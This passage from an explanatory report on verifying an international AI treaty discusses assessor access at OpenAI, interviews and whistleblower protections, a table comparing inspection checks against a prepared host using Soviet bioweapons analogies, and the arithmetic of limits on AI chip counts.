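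An outside researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that standards for such assessments did not yet exist and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A treaty inspector would need to check whether the host keeps its commitments, with a right of access that the host could not withdraw.

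A small team given generous access may still receive more material than it can analyse. After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers had six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged the limitation of relying on AI agents in their own report.

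### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews need little new technology. Inspectors could question engineers separately about what a run was for and compare their answers with one another and with the records. RAND considers interviews simple and familiar from other treaties, but says their value depends on how well people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, though a government could abuse them.

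The host must also allow staff to speak. Apollo may interview OpenAI employees, but it cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which gives employees who want to report wrongdoing good reason not to make contact.

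A whistleblower could approach inspectors without the employer's permission. The whistleblower's report would be most credible if it contained details that inspectors could check. If an engineer named the cluster, the dates and the declared job used as cover, inspectors could compare those details with power readings and network records, whereas a claim that a company was "training something dangerous" would give them little to investigate. A copy of the instructions for the run, or a second witness, would help to rule out a mistake or a personal grudge. Inspectors would also have to ask whether the engineer could have known the run's purpose.

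To report safely, an employee needs a channel that the employer cannot monitor, a clear rule on what to disclose, and protection against dismissal and prosecution. RAND suggests narrowly defined, non-public programmes that would let a whistleblower report a violation without publishing model weights. It considers them nearly ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

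By late 2026 the law provided some of this protection. California's SB 53, which took effect in January, covers employees of advanced AI developers whose jobs involve critical safety risks. Their employers cannot legally punish them for telling state or federal authorities, or certain managers, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

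These laws mainly protect people from their employers. If an engineer on a secret state project reported it, the government he accused might prosecute him in its own courts for revealing official secrets. He and his family might need asylum abroad. A treaty could require its members to let people report confidentially to an international body, but a government already breaking the treaty might ignore that duty too.

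A recent dispute shows why formal rights may not be enough to make people feel safe. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed that account. Whichever side is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator.

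Waiting for defectors is also slow. Biopreparat had existed for more than 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik defected, and another 15 months passed before foreign specialists entered his old institute. Whistleblowers could help stop a three-month training run only if they could report it within days and inspectors then had the right to demand, almost immediately, access to the cluster or a temporary pause in its work.

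### How the checks fare against a prepared host

The table shows whether each check would work if the host had prepared the site, as the Soviet hosts did in 1991, and whether it would show purpose or only activity. The Soviet comparisons are about the kind of evidence each check would provide.

| Check | Nearest Soviet evidence | Would it work on a prepared host? | Purpose or activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
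| Chip inventory | Satellite images of institutes | Yes, if tracking starts at the factory | Neither, only capacity |
| Power sensors | Airport records of the wind in April 1979 | Partly; the host could disguise a run but not easily erase secure readings | Activity |
| Network taps | Intercepted messages | Partly; the host could disguise the traffic | Activity |
| Declarations | The Soviet declaration of 1987 | No, without other checks | The purpose the host claims |
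| Re-running samples | Preserved tissue that pathologists examined again | Yes, if the host cannot predict the sample or fake the results | Activity, and a model's abilities |
| Attestation | Project files the KGB controlled | Only if the chips resist tampering | Activity in detail, with clues to purpose |
| Resident inspectors | The visits of January 1991 | Better than short visits, since the host must keep up the deception | Some evidence of both |
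| Interviews | Technicians who admitted smallpox research | Poorly, if the host coaches or selects staff | Purpose, if the answers are honest |
| Whistleblowers | Pasechnik and Alibek | Yes, if they know about the preparations | Purpose, if they know it |

Evidence of what the chips computed is enough to check compliance with a rule that forbids training above a set amount of compute. A treaty that allowed safety research on a dangerous ability but banned developing it as a weapon would also require evidence of purpose, and even a perfect record of the code and data might not provide that.

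### Limiting the number of chips

Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting how many AI chips each state may own. Inspectors would then only have to find and count the chips, including any hidden or smuggled ones. A state over the limit could not excuse the extra chips by saying they were for medical research or safety tests. Companies could also keep more of their secrets.

But the limit on chips might have to be very low. At the speeds assumed in the earlier diversion calculation, one chip completes about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. A state with more than about 800 such chips could therefore reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations within a year. To keep a state below 10^27 operations, the limit would be about 79,000 chips. RAND cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

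A low limit on chips would also take computing away from hospitals, scientists and businesses that do not intend to train a prohibited model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would avoid part of this loss by letting people keep using existing AI, but that requires some of the checks on use that a simple chip limit would make unnecessary.

Governments would have to revise a chip limit as algorithms improved, just as they would a compute limit. They would also have to base it on performance, because newer chips calculate faster. RAND thinks it is probably unrealistic to prevent a given AI capability indefinitely. It treats restrictions on making and acquiring chips as a costly way to gain time to prepare defences. The missile treaty of 1987 had no comparable civilian cost, because missiles such as the SS-20 had no civilian use.
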